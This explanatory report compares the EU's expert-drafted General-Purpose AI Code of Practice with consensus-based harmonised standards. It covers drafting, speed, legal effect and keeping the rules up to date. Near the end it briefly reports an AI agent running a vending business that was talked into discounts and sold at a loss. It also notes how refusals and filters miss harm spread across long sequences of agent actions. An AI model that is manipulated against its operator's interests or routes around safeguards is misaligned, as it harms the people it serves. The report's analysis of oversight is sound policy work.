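# Expert-Drafted Codes of Practice or Consensus Standards for Frontier AI Safety

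## How codes and standards are made, and the argument for codes

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It covers, among other things, "high-risk" AI systems, such as certain biometric systems and AI safety components in regulated products, and general-purpose AI models, the large models that underlie products like ChatGPT. For both, the Act states duties in general terms and relies on other documents for the detail. For high-risk systems, those documents are harmonised standards, which are technical texts that committees in recognised standards bodies agree by consensus. For general-purpose models, the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code). Independent experts wrote the Code at the invitation of the European Commission, the EU's executive,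 which published it on 10 July 2025. Model developers can choose whether to sign it.

Any government that wants rules for frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) has to decide who will write the details and how. The EU has tried both expert-drafted codes and consensus standards under one law, so its experience is the obvious place to look.

### What the Act requires, and what it leaves open

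The rules on general-purpose models apply to the provider, meaning a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which reproduces the consolidated text, lists four duties for providers. They must keep technical documentation of the model, covering training, testing and evaluation results, and give it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect notices from rights holders reserving their works. They must also publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties, unless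 the model belongs to the Act's top class.

That top class is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs to it once training has taken more than 10^25 computing operations. Systemic risk means, roughly, a risk that comes with the capabilities of the most advanced models and that could do large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, which reproduces the legal text, providers of such models have to:

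- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay";
- ensure an "adequate level" of cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

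A compliance officer who had only Article 55 to work from would not know which risks to test for, how hard the testers should try, how many days count as undue delay, or what kind of attacker the security must withstand. The AI Office would have to decide case by case what "adequate" means and defend each decision against a company that knows the technology better than the Office does.

There are still sound reasons to write a law in general terms. Parliaments amend statutes slowly, and a regulator may learn very little about a 2026 model from a test that seemed demanding when the Act passed in 2024. General wording also lets developers find cheaper ways to reach the same result and lets authorities respond to problems that nobody foresaw. The drawback is that the law states a duty without specifying the conduct that would meet it, so a second text has to do so. The need for that text has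 become more pressing since 2 August 2026, the date from which the AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

### How a harmonised standard comes about

EU product law has used standards to fill this kind of gap for decades. The Commission sends a formal request to one or more of three recognised bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, specifying which legal requirements the standards must cover. For the AI Act, the European Commission's *General FAQ* on standards lists ten areas, all concerning high-risk systems, including risk management, dataset quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before sending a request, the Commission must consult stakeholders and the AI Board, through which member states advise on the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 40*).

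CEN and CENELEC accepted the request, and JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Experts from companies, universities and civil society join the committee through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend as counsellors and observers but do not draft. In each working group, the convenor judges, with the group's agreement, whether a draft has consensus.

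CEN's guidance note on voting, *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" from any important interest on a point of substance, reached through a process that tries to reconcile conflicting arguments. This is a weaker condition than unanimity, which CEN defines as the absence of negative votes. But an important interest can still prevent consensus by continuing to object on a point of substance, so the drafters have every reason to look for wording that the objector can accept.

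The committee's draft goes out to public enquiry, where anyone with an interest may comment but only the national standards bodies vote. CEN expects each body to collect the views of industry, authorities and civil society in its country and to cast a vote that reflects the balance of those views. A body that cannot reach a national position should abstain, and one that votes against must give full reasons. After the committee has dealt with the comments, the national bodies vote again on the final draft. *How we work*, itsstandards.eu's description of the same European procedure, notes that this formal vote weights each country by population. Nobody may make technical changes between the formal vote and publication. If the enquiry goes well enough, the bodies can skip the formal vote.

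Even then, the standard has no special standing under the AI Act. The Commission first reviews it against the legal requirements. If the review is favourable, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, and the legal benefit starts. An annex to the standard shows which clause answers which requirement. EN 18286, a quality management standard, reached the stage before publication on 12 July 2026, when CEN and CENELEC adopted the text, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026).

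No harmonised standard exists for general-purpose models. MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reported that the Commission was delaying the start of work on one so that it could test the Code first. The EU therefore has a code for frontier models and standards for other subjects, such as biometric identification and AI in medical devices. Any comparison of the two methods based on the EU's experience has to allow for that difference in subject.

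### Where codes of practice came from

Codes of practice entered the Act late. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps current, lists that chapter among the changes made by Parliament and the Council, which represents member-state governments. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had pushed both to act. The Council wanted to extend the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems through a later Commission decision, while Parliament wanted specific duties for "foundation models" in the statute itself, but neither position included codes of practice.

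In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy circulated an informal paper in which they objected to imposing untested norms on foundation models. For the time being, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with model cards (short public descriptions of what a model does and where it fails) and perhaps European standards later. Codes of practice then appeared in the text that came out of the trilogue, the closed final negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission. The codes probably derive from the three governments' paper, given the timing and the resemblance, but the negotiators left no public record of how they came to include them.

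Codes of practice come from self-regulation, in which the industry writes the rules, and this is slightly awkward for anyone who admires the Code as a model of independent expertise. Article 56, the provision on codes, does not settle who should draft them. The AI Office is to "encourage and facilitate" the drawing-up of codes and may invite providers to participate. Independent experts come last in a list of those who "may support the process", after civil society, industry, academia and the companies that build on others' models. The AI Office chose to have independent experts draft the Code, and it could run the next one differently without any change in the law.

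### How the Code came about

The AI Office issued its call for participants on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force, and opened a consultation that drew 427 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening plenary at the end of September. The Office set up four working groups, which dealt with transparency and copyright; identifying and assessing systemic risks; technical measures to reduce those risks; and risk management and governance inside the companies. Thirteen independent experts, appointed by the Office as chairs and vice-chairs, led the groups and wrote the text.

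They produced three drafts, and the drafts changed a good deal along the way:

| Date | Text | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2024 | First draft | 36 pages of measures and sub-measures |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft | 66 pages of commitments, measures and performance indicators |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft | Eighteen commitments, sixteen of them only for models with systemic risk, across four documents |
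| 10 July 2025 | Final Code | Three chapters: Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security |

After each draft, participants sent in written comments, and the chairs held plenaries, workshops for providers, and meetings with the AI Board and members of the European Parliament. The chairs then made the decisions themselves, without a vote or any rule requiring consensus. They could keep a provision that some or even most participants rejected, and on occasion they did. Their freedom in practice is harder to judge, because a code that no large developer would sign, or that the Commission would not accept, would have been useless. The chairs must have known fairly well by July 2025 what each side would refuse.

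Two further steps made the text usable. Providers sign a form committing to follow the Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. On 1 August 2025, the AI Office and the AI Board published their adequacy assessment, the official finding that the Code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, which began to apply the next day. For future codes, the Commission makes this finding alone, though it must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

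### What each text does in law

Article 53(4) sets out the legal effect of codes and standards, and Article 55(2) repeats it for models with systemic risk. Providers may rely on a code of practice "to demonstrate compliance" with their duties until a harmonised standard is published. Compliance with a harmonised standard "grants providers the presumption of conformity" for the duties the standard covers. A provider that uses neither must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

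The presumption shifts the burden of proof. The European Commission explains that once a product meets a standard referenced in the Official Journal, the authorities must disprove conformity. Suppose the AI Office suspects that a provider guards its model poorly against theft. If a harmonised standard on model security existed and the provider met it, the Office would have to prove that the provider had broken the Act anyway. A provider that follows the Code is in a weaker position. It can show that it took all the Code's security measures, which is useful evidence. But the Office may still conclude from the facts of the case that the protection was inadequate, without first having to overcome a presumption.

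Codes do not give developers the presumption of conformity that harmonised standards do, though accounts of the Act sometimes confuse the two. EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *An introduction to Codes of Practice for the AI Act*, an explainer from the drafting period, describes compliance with the codes as a "presumption of conformity" that would hold until standards arrived. The wording of Article 53(4) never supported this, and legislators removed any doubt in July 2026, when they amended the Act through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Its recital 41 describes the legal effect of codes as limited and adds that they "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Recitals explain a law and do not create duties or rights, but this one is consistent with the articles. For now, the difference does not disadvantage frontier developers, since none of them could obtain the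 presumption without a harmonised standard for their models.

Three neighbouring terms are easy to confuse with these two instruments.

- **Common specifications** are technical rules that the Commission adopts itself when it has requested a standard and the standards bodies have declined, missed the deadline or delivered something deficient.
- **Common rules** are the Commission's fallback for general-purpose models if no code was ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office found the code inadequate.
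- **General validity** was a status across the whole EU that the Commission could give a code by formal decision, until the amendment of July 2026 deleted the power.

The European Commission's *Article 41* shows that common specifications also bring a presumption of conformity, so the Commission's own FAQ is slightly inaccurate when it calls the presumption "unique to harmonised standards". A text can therefore have the stronger legal effect without consensus among stakeholders. The Commission cannot yet use this route for frontier models, because it must first request a standard and that request must fail, and it has not made the request.

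### Four questions inside one

The question of whether codes are better than standards combines four questions: who drafts the text, how a draft becomes final, what legal effect the text has, and what it contains. Each of the EU's two examples has a fixed combination of answers.

| | The Code | Harmonised standards under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | Thirteen appointed experts | Committee members who join through national standards bodies |
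| Decision rule | The chairs decide after consultation | Consensus in the committee, then votes by national bodies |
| Legal effect | Helps a signatory demonstrate compliance | Presumption of conformity, once the reference is in the Official Journal |
| Content | Documentation, copyright, management of systemic risk | Requirements for high-risk systems and their providers' quality management |

Neither law nor logic requires the features in each bundle to go together, and some existing cases mix them. In October 2025, with several AI Act standards badly late, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC departed from their usual way of drafting. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish the six most delayed drafts, which the working groups would then see "for information and final comments". *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate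 the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the drafts would still go to public enquiry, but if the result was positive, they would skip the formal vote and the comments would be held for the next version. A few experts would therefore do the drafting within a system that otherwise keeps its consensus rule and its legal effect. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary.

The word "code" doesn't indicate who wrote a document either. EU data protection law and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also provide for codes, but the regulated companies or their associations write them. Article 56 lists the summary of training content as a subject for the general-purpose code, but AI Office officials wrote the template for that summary themselves, without expert drafters or a consensus process. Every provider must use the template, whether or not it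 signed the Code.

Legislators can change a document's legal effect without changing its text. In July 2026 they abolished general validity without altering the Code, and they could also amend the Act to give an expert-drafted code the presumption of conformity. If a standard protects a company better in a dispute with the AI Office, it does so because Articles 40 and 53 give it that presumption, and the committee's working methods have little to do with it.

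The same caution applies to the Code's apparent strengths, which may not be the result of expert drafting. The experts worked to a statutory deadline of 2 May 2025, and the Commission could impose common rules if the process failed. They also wrote for a small number of companies, most of which already had safety policies, while JTC 21 writes for a far larger and more varied group of businesses. If the legislators had given a standards committee one narrow subject, a handful of addressees and a credible threat, it might have worked faster than JTC 21 did on the high-risk requirements, but nobody has tried this.

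### The argument for codes

With these distinctions in hand, the case for expert-drafted codes as the template for frontier AI safety comes to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Frontier AI changes faster than bodies that work by consensus can write and amend their standards.
2. A small group of independent experts, free to decide without consensus, can write a first text faster, and can revise it faster when the facts change.
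3. Such a group can require concrete measures, meaning duties specific enough for an outsider to check whether a developer delivered a particular act, deadline or safeguard. Consensus drafting tends to remove these and to leave process-level requirements, which oblige a developer to have a procedure without fixing what the procedure must yield.
4. Expert drafting has costs. Industry may shape the text for its own benefit (capture), the authors have no democratic mandate, and there may be few ways to review what they wrote. But these costs are no worse than those of standards bodies, or institutions can repair them without losing the speed and the concreteness.
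5. Legislators should therefore leave the detail of frontier AI safety rules to expert-drafted codes rather than to consensus standards.

The premise about the pace of AI is the easiest to accept, but it gives the least support for having experts draft the rules. If consensus is too slow, that is an equally good reason to let officials write them, as the Commission would do with common specifications. Choosing experts over officials requires a further reason, such as greater knowledge or independence.

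The premise about speed combines two claims, that codes can be written quickly and that they can be revised quickly, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A group of experts may write quickly because it has a single purpose and a deadline. Once the text is published, the group's work is finished, and somebody must reconvene it before anything can change. A standards committee is slow but permanent. For a technology that changes as fast as AI, the second version of a rule may matter more than the first, and a code that was drafted quickly but then left unchanged for years would ossify as badly as any standard.

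No committee has attempted a consensus standard for the EU on the same duties as the Code, so nobody can compare the two texts to see which concrete measures consensus removed. CEN's definition of consensus gives some reason to expect dilution, because sustained opposition from one important interest is enough to hold up a clause. But the definition does not rule out numbers, deadlines or mandatory safeguards, and a committee whose members all wanted a firm rule could adopt one. The Code's chairs also needed companies to sign, and a company that can refuse has leverage over an expert much as it has over a committee.

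The fourth premise, about the drawbacks of codes, is the most open to challenge because it offers two defences that need different support. The claim that these drawbacks are "no worse" than those of standards depends on how standards bodies behave in practice, and it can be true even if the Code's process had serious faults. The claim that they "can be repaired" is about institutional design, and here the premises begin to conflict. Wider consultation, a vote by elected representatives or a right of challenge in court would each answer a complaint about legitimacy or review, but each would also take time and give opponents of a strict measure another chance to weaken it. A repair that turned the code into a slow negotiation would save the fourth premise but undermine the second and third.

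The argument also assumes, without stating it, that developers will follow a code they are free to refuse and that does not bring the presumption of conformity. Without this assumption the conclusion does not follow, however quickly and concretely the experts write. Its defenders can point to the long list of companies that signed. A sceptic would answer that signing while the rules were new, and before the AI Office had begun to enforce them, is weak evidence of what those companies will do when a measure becomes expensive.

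## Speed: how long each method took to produce a usable text

The EU's experience provides dates to test the claim that a few experts can produce a first text sooner than a committee can. The fairest measure is the time from when a public authority asks for the text to when the text first has legal effect, because a developer gains no legal benefit from following it before then. The Code reached that point with its adequacy assessment, and a harmonised standard reaches it when its reference is published in the Official Journal. This measure does not account for the text's quality or how easy it is to revise later.

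### The two timelines

The Code took a year, from the call for participants on 30 July 2024 to the adequacy assessment on 1 August 2025. The chairs missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 by ten weeks, and the delay built up towards the end. The second draft came only five weeks after the first. The third was due in the week of 17 February 2025, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), but came out on 11 March. The final text took another four months, over a third of the drafting period. This last step probably took longest because the final text had to settle disputes that earlier drafts could leave open, and companies had to be willing to sign it.

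The Commission sent its first request for standards to CEN and CENELEC on 22 May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal. The European Parliament gives the original deadline as April 2025. The two bodies reported "significant delays" in September 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). By April 2025 the working deadline was August 2025, and CEN and CENELEC told Euronews (2025) that they would miss it too. The Commission nevertheless set a deadline of 31 August 2025 in a new request on 23 June, which left the committee ten weeks for work that CEN and CENELEC had already said would run into 2026. No standard was finished by the deadline.

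EN 18286, which covers the quality management systems companies use to control their development work, was the first standard to be completed. The working group agreed on the draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The public enquiry closed on 22 January 2026. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists 11 June as the closing date of a formal approval vote. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and it gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published the reference, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

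| | The Code | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | 30 July 2024 | 22 May 2023 |
| First deadline | 2 May 2025 | April 2025 |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | 12 July 2026 |
| Legal effect | 1 August 2025 | 14 October 2026 |
| Months from mandate to legal effect | 12 | almost 41 |
| Months from the Act's entry into force to legal effect | 12 | 26 |

In the last two rows, the standard took more than three times as long as the Code when counted from the mandate, and a little over twice as long when counted from 1 August 2024, when the Act entered into force. There is a case for each count. The committee had a head start of more than a year, but it spent that time working towards a law whose wording was still changing, and the Commission had to revise its request to match the final Act.

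The table also makes the standards look faster than they were, since it shows only the quickest of them. On 21 October 2026 the European Parliament described the rest as still in development. Nine of the ten subjects in the request therefore had no standard with legal effect. Several are now expected only by April 2027, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*, a news report from a civil society project. That would be nearly four years after the first request, and after the June 2025 request expires on 28 February 2027.

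### Where the committee's time went

The difficulty of reaching consensus explains only part of the time EN 18286 took. The working group agreed on a draft after almost 29 months, but the draft had no legal effect until exactly a year later. The enquiry took about three months of that year, comment resolution and the approval vote nearly five, adoption one, and the Commission's assessment and publication the last three. The Code took about a year from start to finish, so on this timetable the standard would have needed about as long even if the working group had agreed on a draft at its first meeting.

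Part of that year is spent checking the standard against the law. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that independent consultants appointed by the Commission examine the annex linking clauses to legal provisions before the Commission's own review. The adequacy assessment of the Code, by comparison, appeared 22 days after the final text. Part of the difference may be due to the stronger legal effect of a standard, which gives the Commission a good reason to read the text closely.

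Several factors contributed to the 29 months before the agreement, and nobody has measured how much each mattered. One is the committee's size. Adam Leon Smith, a standards practitioner who chairs the AIQI Consortium, writes that it had hundreds of experts, with heated disputes among them over working methods, participation rules and governance. Many had never drafted a standard. Most experts on such committees also have other jobs, but this can't explain much of the gap with the Code, whose chairs were unpaid as well.

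Handling comments is also slow. In November 2025, two and a half years after the first request for standards, the group on risk management was still working clause by clause through requests to reconsider earlier decisions. It had dealt with those on definitions and on the requirements for a risk management system, but not those on the process itself. The groups on datasets and bias hoped to have working drafts, an early stage, by December. Work shared with the international standards bodies adds further delay. According to ETUC, the standard on logging, which ISO leads, was registered in mid-September 2025 and then spent two months in translation before a three-month ballot could open.

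The subject was also hard. The Commission asked for standards in areas that Smith describes as having "no existing state of the art". Normally a standard describes a test that independent laboratories can repeat with matching results. An AI model may give different outputs for the same input, so the drafters first have to define how much variation is acceptable and how to measure it. Bisconti and Galisai add that evaluation methods are immature. A small group of appointed experts would have run into the same problem if the Commission had asked it for the same tests, so this part of the delay is little evidence about consensus as a method.

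### The emergency measures and the protest

By autumn 2025 CEN and CENELEC had decided that the normal procedure would take too long. On 30 September their technical boards stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request until the public enquiries on the requested standards had ended and the working groups had dealt with the comments. Two weeks later CEN and CENELEC adopted the more contentious package, which set up a small drafting group for six late drafts and made the formal vote optional. The aim was to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

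The experts who had been leading the work objected almost at once. In a letter reported in MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025), the leaders of several AI standards asked for the consensus process to be restored, arguing that the measures broke the bodies' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, reports that drafters also warned that the measures were likely to seriously harm standardisation. The affected drafts cover trustworthiness, datasets and bias, which are among the subjects that had been hardest to agree on.

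CEN-CENELEC answered that the enquiry would remain open to all national members and stakeholders. This is a fair reply to the charge of secrecy, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint about consensus, because experts who may only comment on a finished draft can no longer delay it. The objectors were defending their control over the drafts as well as a principle. The chair of JTC 21 then drew up an implementation plan to take account of the concerns.

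Whether the measures saved any time is still unclear. EN 18286 can't serve as a test, because its working group reached agreement on the day the boards' meeting opened, and the standard seems to have gone through the formal vote that the package made optional. None of the six delayed drafts had become a harmonised standard by 21 October 2026, three weeks into the target quarter. Still, the decision suggests that the standards bodies themselves believed drafting by a small group would be faster. Under time pressure, they assigned the drafting to a few selected experts and limited everyone else to commenting, which is roughly how the AI Office had organised the Code.

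### How the delay changed the law

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but companies would have had no harmonised standard to follow for most of them. The amending regulation of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed these protections for the public. The rules for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and law enforcement will apply 16 months later, from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products will apply 12 months later, from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

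Missing standards were only part of the reason for the postponement. In the regulation's second recital, the European Union says compliance had become more burdensome than expected because the standards were late and because member states were late in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment frameworks. Legislators might have postponed some duties even if JTC 21 had finished on time.

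The duties for general-purpose models, by contrast, took effect on schedule in August 2025. They would have applied without the Code, but its publication removed the most obvious argument for delaying them.

### What the gap in speed can prove

The Code was quicker by any count, but the two projects differed in more than drafting method. JTC 21 had to cover systems as different as medical devices and recruitment software, while the Code was written for a few dozen companies at most (26 had signed by the summer of 2025). A direct comparison is still impossible because, according to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models as of October 2026.

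The consequences of failure also differed, which may matter more than the difference in scope. Both projects missed their deadlines. But the companies covered by the Code knew that if it failed, the Commission could impose common rules over which they would have much less influence, so they had good reason to want the chairs to finish. The chairs did, and the assessment was completed with a day to spare. When the standards were late, the legislators postponed the duties, so a company that preferred to comply later had nothing to lose from another round of comments in JTC 21. Nobody has shown that any company delayed the work on purpose.

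On paper, the Commission could also have threatened the standards bodies with common specifications. Instead, it has been preparing interim guidelines in case the standards are late, CADE reports. These guidelines may help companies, but they don't carry the presumption of conformity, so they put less pressure on the committee than rival official specifications would.

Part of the gap does seem to come from the method. Any harmonised standard has to go through some form of the enquiry, votes and legal checks that followed the agreement on EN 18286. If the Commission requested a standard for frontier models in December 2026 and the drafters agreed on a text the same day, a similar timetable would give it legal effect in December 2027. Skipping the formal vote would save some of that time. The chairs of the Code avoided most of this wait by consulting in rounds while they drafted and holding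 no vote at the end.

### The price of haste

One of the law professors who co-wrote the copyright chapter has since warned that haste never makes for good law. The professor argues that accelerated rule-making tends to produce unclear or insufficient rules, and that having many participants and little time makes it hard to say who is responsible for the result. The warning deserves weight because a co-writer might have been expected to defend the outcome. The best example is the AI Act itself, whose negotiators, in their hurry, left it unclear which of two procedures counted as the "approval" that gave a code its legal effect.

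The Code was drafted so quickly that some participants struggled to keep up. The member states' steering group on general-purpose models first met on 27 November 2024, 13 days after the first draft was published. The chairs received 354 written submissions on that draft and published the next one on 19 December. Participants then had until 15 January to comment on 66 pages, over Christmas and New Year. A large developer can assign staff to this work, but a small charity, or a national ministry that is still hiring its AI team, will often miss the deadline or submit only a brief, superficial response.

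It is harder to show that haste damaged the text. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a review of the Code for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, calls it an acceptable compromise and a first step. The review traces the Code's main weaknesses to concessions made during the negotiations, particularly in the last few months. Experts in the working groups said the Commission became markedly less open from about the third draft. Those were the slowest months of the process, so bargaining is a likelier cause of these weaknesses than speed.

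## Keeping the rules up to date after adoption

The Code was up to date when it came out in July 2025. Its chairs could name OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models it covered, and all three were only months old. Quick drafting made this possible, but the Code becomes less current with every new generation of models, so the argument for codes also depends on revising them quickly.

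People often complain that standards ossify, meaning that they stay the same after the facts behind them have changed. Most of the causes have little to do with consensus and apply to the Code too.

### Why an adopted text tends to stay as it is

Companies build their compliance work around the current rules. A signatory of the Safety and Security chapter has to write a Framework, its own rules for managing systemic risk, and send the AI Office a report on each model before release. This takes staff and often outside evaluators. When the rules change, part of that work becomes useless, and the companies that complied most thoroughly have the most to redo.

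The Code also depends on companies' consent. The signature form commits a company to the text of 10 July 2025, so a revised version would presumably need new signatures, giving each company another chance to refuse. The Commission would then have to find the new text adequate before anyone could rely on it. That step took 22 days in 2025, so it shouldn't be much of an obstacle. Collecting the signatures could be harder, especially if the revision made the rules stricter.

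A revision would also reopen a compromise between the companies, the Commission and the chairs. Anyone who fears a worse outcome, including people who want strict rules, has a reason to leave the text alone. In November 2026 three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders that the latest models had acquired dangerous capabilities for cyberattacks. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they asked for full enforcement of the existing Code and for the means to verify what companies declare. The newsletter does not list a new Code among their requests. The groups may have feared a weaker text, or thought enforcement more urgent so soon after the AI Office gained its powers.

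No one has the standing job of rewriting the Code, whereas JTC 21 has that job for its own standards. The chairs are not allowed to disclose details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's written agreement, so a new team might struggle to find out why a clause is worded the way it is.

### What the review clauses promise

The chairs' first draft had no section on reviewing and updating the Code, but they said a later draft would add one. In March 2025, the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dealt with the subject only in an appendix of recommendations to the AI Office. On the day the final Code was published, the chairs of the safety chapter were still asking the Commission to present an updating mechanism. Their statement accompanies the text in *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns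 on AI risk.

The chairs wanted the code reviewed at regular intervals, such as every two years. Independent experts and other stakeholders would take part, but the reviews would involve less work than the original nine-month drafting process. The chairs also wanted a way to make emergency updates that could take effect immediately, but only in "very rare and exceptional cases". Between reviews, the AI Office was to publish guidance on how to comply as the technology changed.

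The European Commission says that the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and "may propose a streamlined process" for reviews and updates. Counted from publication, the first review is due by July 2027. The Office could leave the text unchanged after a review, since the Act only requires it to encourage and facilitate revision "as appropriate". A streamlined process could include an emergency route for updates, though the Commission does not appear to have set one up.

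Standards have a longer cycle. CEN and ISO, the international standards body, both require a review of each standard at least every five years. Members then decide whether to confirm, revise or withdraw it. A committee may start a review earlier if it sees a need. A revised harmonised standard must go through the same enquiry and checks as a new one, and for EN 18286 these took a year.

On paper, the Code has the shorter cycle, and an outdated code also does less legal harm than an outdated standard. A company that follows an old standard keeps the presumption of conformity as long as the reference to that standard stays in the Official Journal, even if everyone in the field knows that the standard's tests no longer work. The Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office can expect more from a signatory when circumstances have changed.

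### What the AI Office has done instead of revising

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that a revision of the Code had begun. In September, the European Commission's page about the Code still presented the July 2025 text and mentioned no planned change. On 16 November, the AI Office briefed the Advisory Forum, in which companies and civil society groups advise on the Act. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* records a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, and a discussion of AI agents as a possible subject for the Forum's advice, but mentions no new version of the Code.

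The stocktaking is progress. In July 2025 the chairs complained that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for monitoring the frontier of AI development, because its few specialists were always working to urgent deadlines, and asked for a dedicated foresight unit. Whether or not the Office has created one, it now gathers at least some of the information needed for a revision.

Who would draft a revision is undecided. The AI Office returned to appointed experts for its second code, on labelling AI-generated content, and might well do so again. It could also turn to the Signatory Taskforce, a group it chairs of companies that have signed the Code. The Taskforce could start at once, but the regulated companies would then be writing their own rules.

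So far the Taskforce has worked on applying the Code. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice* that it first met at the end of January 2026, with OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among its members, to coordinate on guidance, technical developments and research. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes the fourth meeting, on 17 July, where the AI Office discussed how data on the real-world use of models could improve monitoring after release. This work is useful and may bring companies' practices closer together, but it does not change the Code's text.

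The European Commission has gone further with *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report published on 28 October 2026 that covers only Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The report concentrates on Measure 8.1, which requires providers to assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It interprets the measure as a lawyer would, from its wording, context and purpose, and compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries. It ends with priorities for companies and a detailed checklist.

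This kind of interpretation avoids several causes of ossification because it needs no new signatures or adequacy assessment. Signatories have also accepted in the chapter's opening recitals that they should read the chapter in accordance with "any AI Office guidance on the AI Act". It is less clear whether a report like this one counts as such guidance.

It is still a slow substitute. The report appeared more than 15 months after the Code and focuses on one of the safety chapter's ten commitments. An interpreter can explain what an existing duty means but can't add a duty or move a deadline. If the AI Office treated the report's checklists as the only acceptable reading of the Code, it would in effect revise the Code without the kind of consultation that produced it.

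### The 2025 text and the AI of 2026

The spread of AI agents, the use of powerful models inside companies before release, and the automation of AI research test whether the text is still adequate.

AI agents are systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little human supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the example of an office vending machine that Anthropic had its model Claude run. Claude found suppliers and managed the stock, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who talked it into them, and the business lost money. The failure built up over a month of decisions that each looked minor, which is what makes agents hard to test.

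Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Code covers AI agents more fully than one might expect from a text of mid-2025. Providers have to test models together with the tools and software that let them act, and some of the tests must be open-ended, to look for unexpected behaviour. The Code's list of risk sources includes a model's capacity to learn new tasks and collusion with other AI systems. Every provider under the safety chapter must assess four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Gardhouse and colleagues call the framework comparatively comprehensive and adaptive. They are more critical of the Act's own requirements for high-risk systems, such as accuracy, which presuppose that a task has a correct answer. JTC 21 has to build its standards on those requirements, so the committee would have had trouble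 with agents even if it had worked faster.

The weaknesses the paper identifies are mostly in the safeguards. Filters and refusals work best when the harm lies in one request, such as a question about making an illegal weapon. They work less well when an agent reaches a harmful result through a long series of harmless-looking actions, or gradually adopts bad strategies while pursuing a legitimate goal. The paper also says that mandatory external evaluations take place only at set intervals and are poorly suited to misuse that unfolds over a long period.

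That last criticism is a little too strong. Under Measure 3.5, signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models to help monitor them, unless the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model. Still, an evaluator with access to a model does not see what millions of agents are doing with it. The Code mentions tools for monitoring incidents among agents, but only as an example of a safeguard, and providers may choose others. The article analyses the text of the rules, so it can't establish how well companies protect their agents in practice.

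The AI Office could close much of the gap on agents without revising the Code. The Code requires "appropriate" safeguards, and the Office could explain that, for a model widely used in agents, these include watching for harm across long sequences of actions.

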